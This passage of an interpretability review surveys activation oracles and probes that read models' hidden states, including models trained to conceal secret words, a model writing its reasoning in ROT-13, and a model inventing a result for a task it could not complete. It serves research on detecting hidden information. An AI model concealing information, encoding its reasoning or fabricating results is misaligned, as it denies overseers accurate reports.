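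Recovering stored knowledge is a harder test. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught a target model facts about invented people, then had other models, the readers, answer questions about those people from the target's hidden states. The readers scored zero on every kind of fact. In a second experiment, with more invented people, the researchers also taught the reader the facts. One type of reader then answered about 24% of questions correctly on average. It scored about 27% when it read a target model that had never learned the facts, so it was apparently reporting its own knowledge or guessing.

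These results don't show that the facts were readable in the target's hidden states. In the second experiment, a linear probe on those states also averaged only about 25%. The experiments with these readers used layers 1 to 15 of a 32-layer model, and the target may have retrieved the facts in later layers or not at all. But the comparison with an untaught target shows that a correct description of a model doesn't have to come from that model.

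### When the reader misses what a probe finds

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) has better evidence that the information was available. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the copies' hidden states. They thought an oracle trained on a model with a particular secret might become especially good at finding that secret.

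The opposite happened. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the exact word when reading models that were trained only on the secret-word game and would give hints.

| The oracle trained on hidden states from | Exact word found |
|---|---|
| The original model, without a secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

All three kinds of oracle read the same target models at layer 18 of 36, so the layer and position can't explain the missing words. A test in which a model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret shows this more clearly. The oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. Both words could therefore be read from the hidden states, so the failures came from the oracles.

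Linear probes on the oracle's own layer 33 could identify the secret far better than chance, even when the oracle did not name it. When the researchers removed what the oracle had learned in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word partly recovered. The oracle had therefore received the information but failed to turn it into an answer. Plausibly, the oracle learns not to use the word because its traces are present throughout training and so never help to choose between answers. The gaps were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

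### Choosing where to read

No single layer was best in these experiments. Bazzani and Mossing's standard describer learned from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B but did better on six secret words when given states from an earlier layer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) got better results from layer 22 of the same model than from layer 18, and better still from layers 21 to 25 together. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The logit lens recovered the English words best near layer 58 and much less well at layer 40. Someone who tried only layer 40 might have concluded that the reasoning was unreadable.

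The best positions depend on what the researcher is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions revealed a secret word far more often at the start of the model's turn than elsewhere, so averaging the states from many positions made the word harder to find. If a signal is present at only one of 64 positions, averaging reduces it to 1/64 of its strength. But when a model invented a result for a task it could not complete, the signs were spread over the whole invented passage, and averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. Bauer and colleagues also got better results from more positions when they asked an oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. The answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when they gave the oracle only the final position and 2.10 when they gave it the last 50.

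### Choosing what to compare

A probe also needs training cases in which the possible explanations give different labels, as the rival trials did in Jayabahu's game. Bersia and Gaintseva point out a similar problem with their own data. Their probes identified the target models' secret words almost perfectly, even when the models were discussing something unrelated. But the training and test data included examples from the same models, so a probe could have recognized the model instead of its word. Training several models on each word and testing the probe on models it hadn't seen would show which it had recognized.

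Another useful comparison is with a capable reader that sees only the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and a book's historical period. Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text, which suggests that those states contained clues it couldn't use in an answer. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone. The model that wrote the descriptions was also initially trained on summaries by another strong model, which may have contributed to the gain in accuracy.

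Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made this comparison on behaviour that no one had trained into the models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min". Another model predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour, and its predictions were no better with descriptions from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

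A model may contain information that a method fails to elicit. In one test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only 50% of the time because it usually answered "No". Its relative preference for "Yes" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

A successful reading doesn't prove that the model holds a belief either. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, with more training, descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better but also included more unsupported details. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer doesn't indicate how certain the oracle is.

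Repeated sampling can provide a rough measure of certainty. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy on the accepted answers rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Even unanimous answers can be wrong, because an oracle that reports its own knowledge may repeat the same error in all ten samples.
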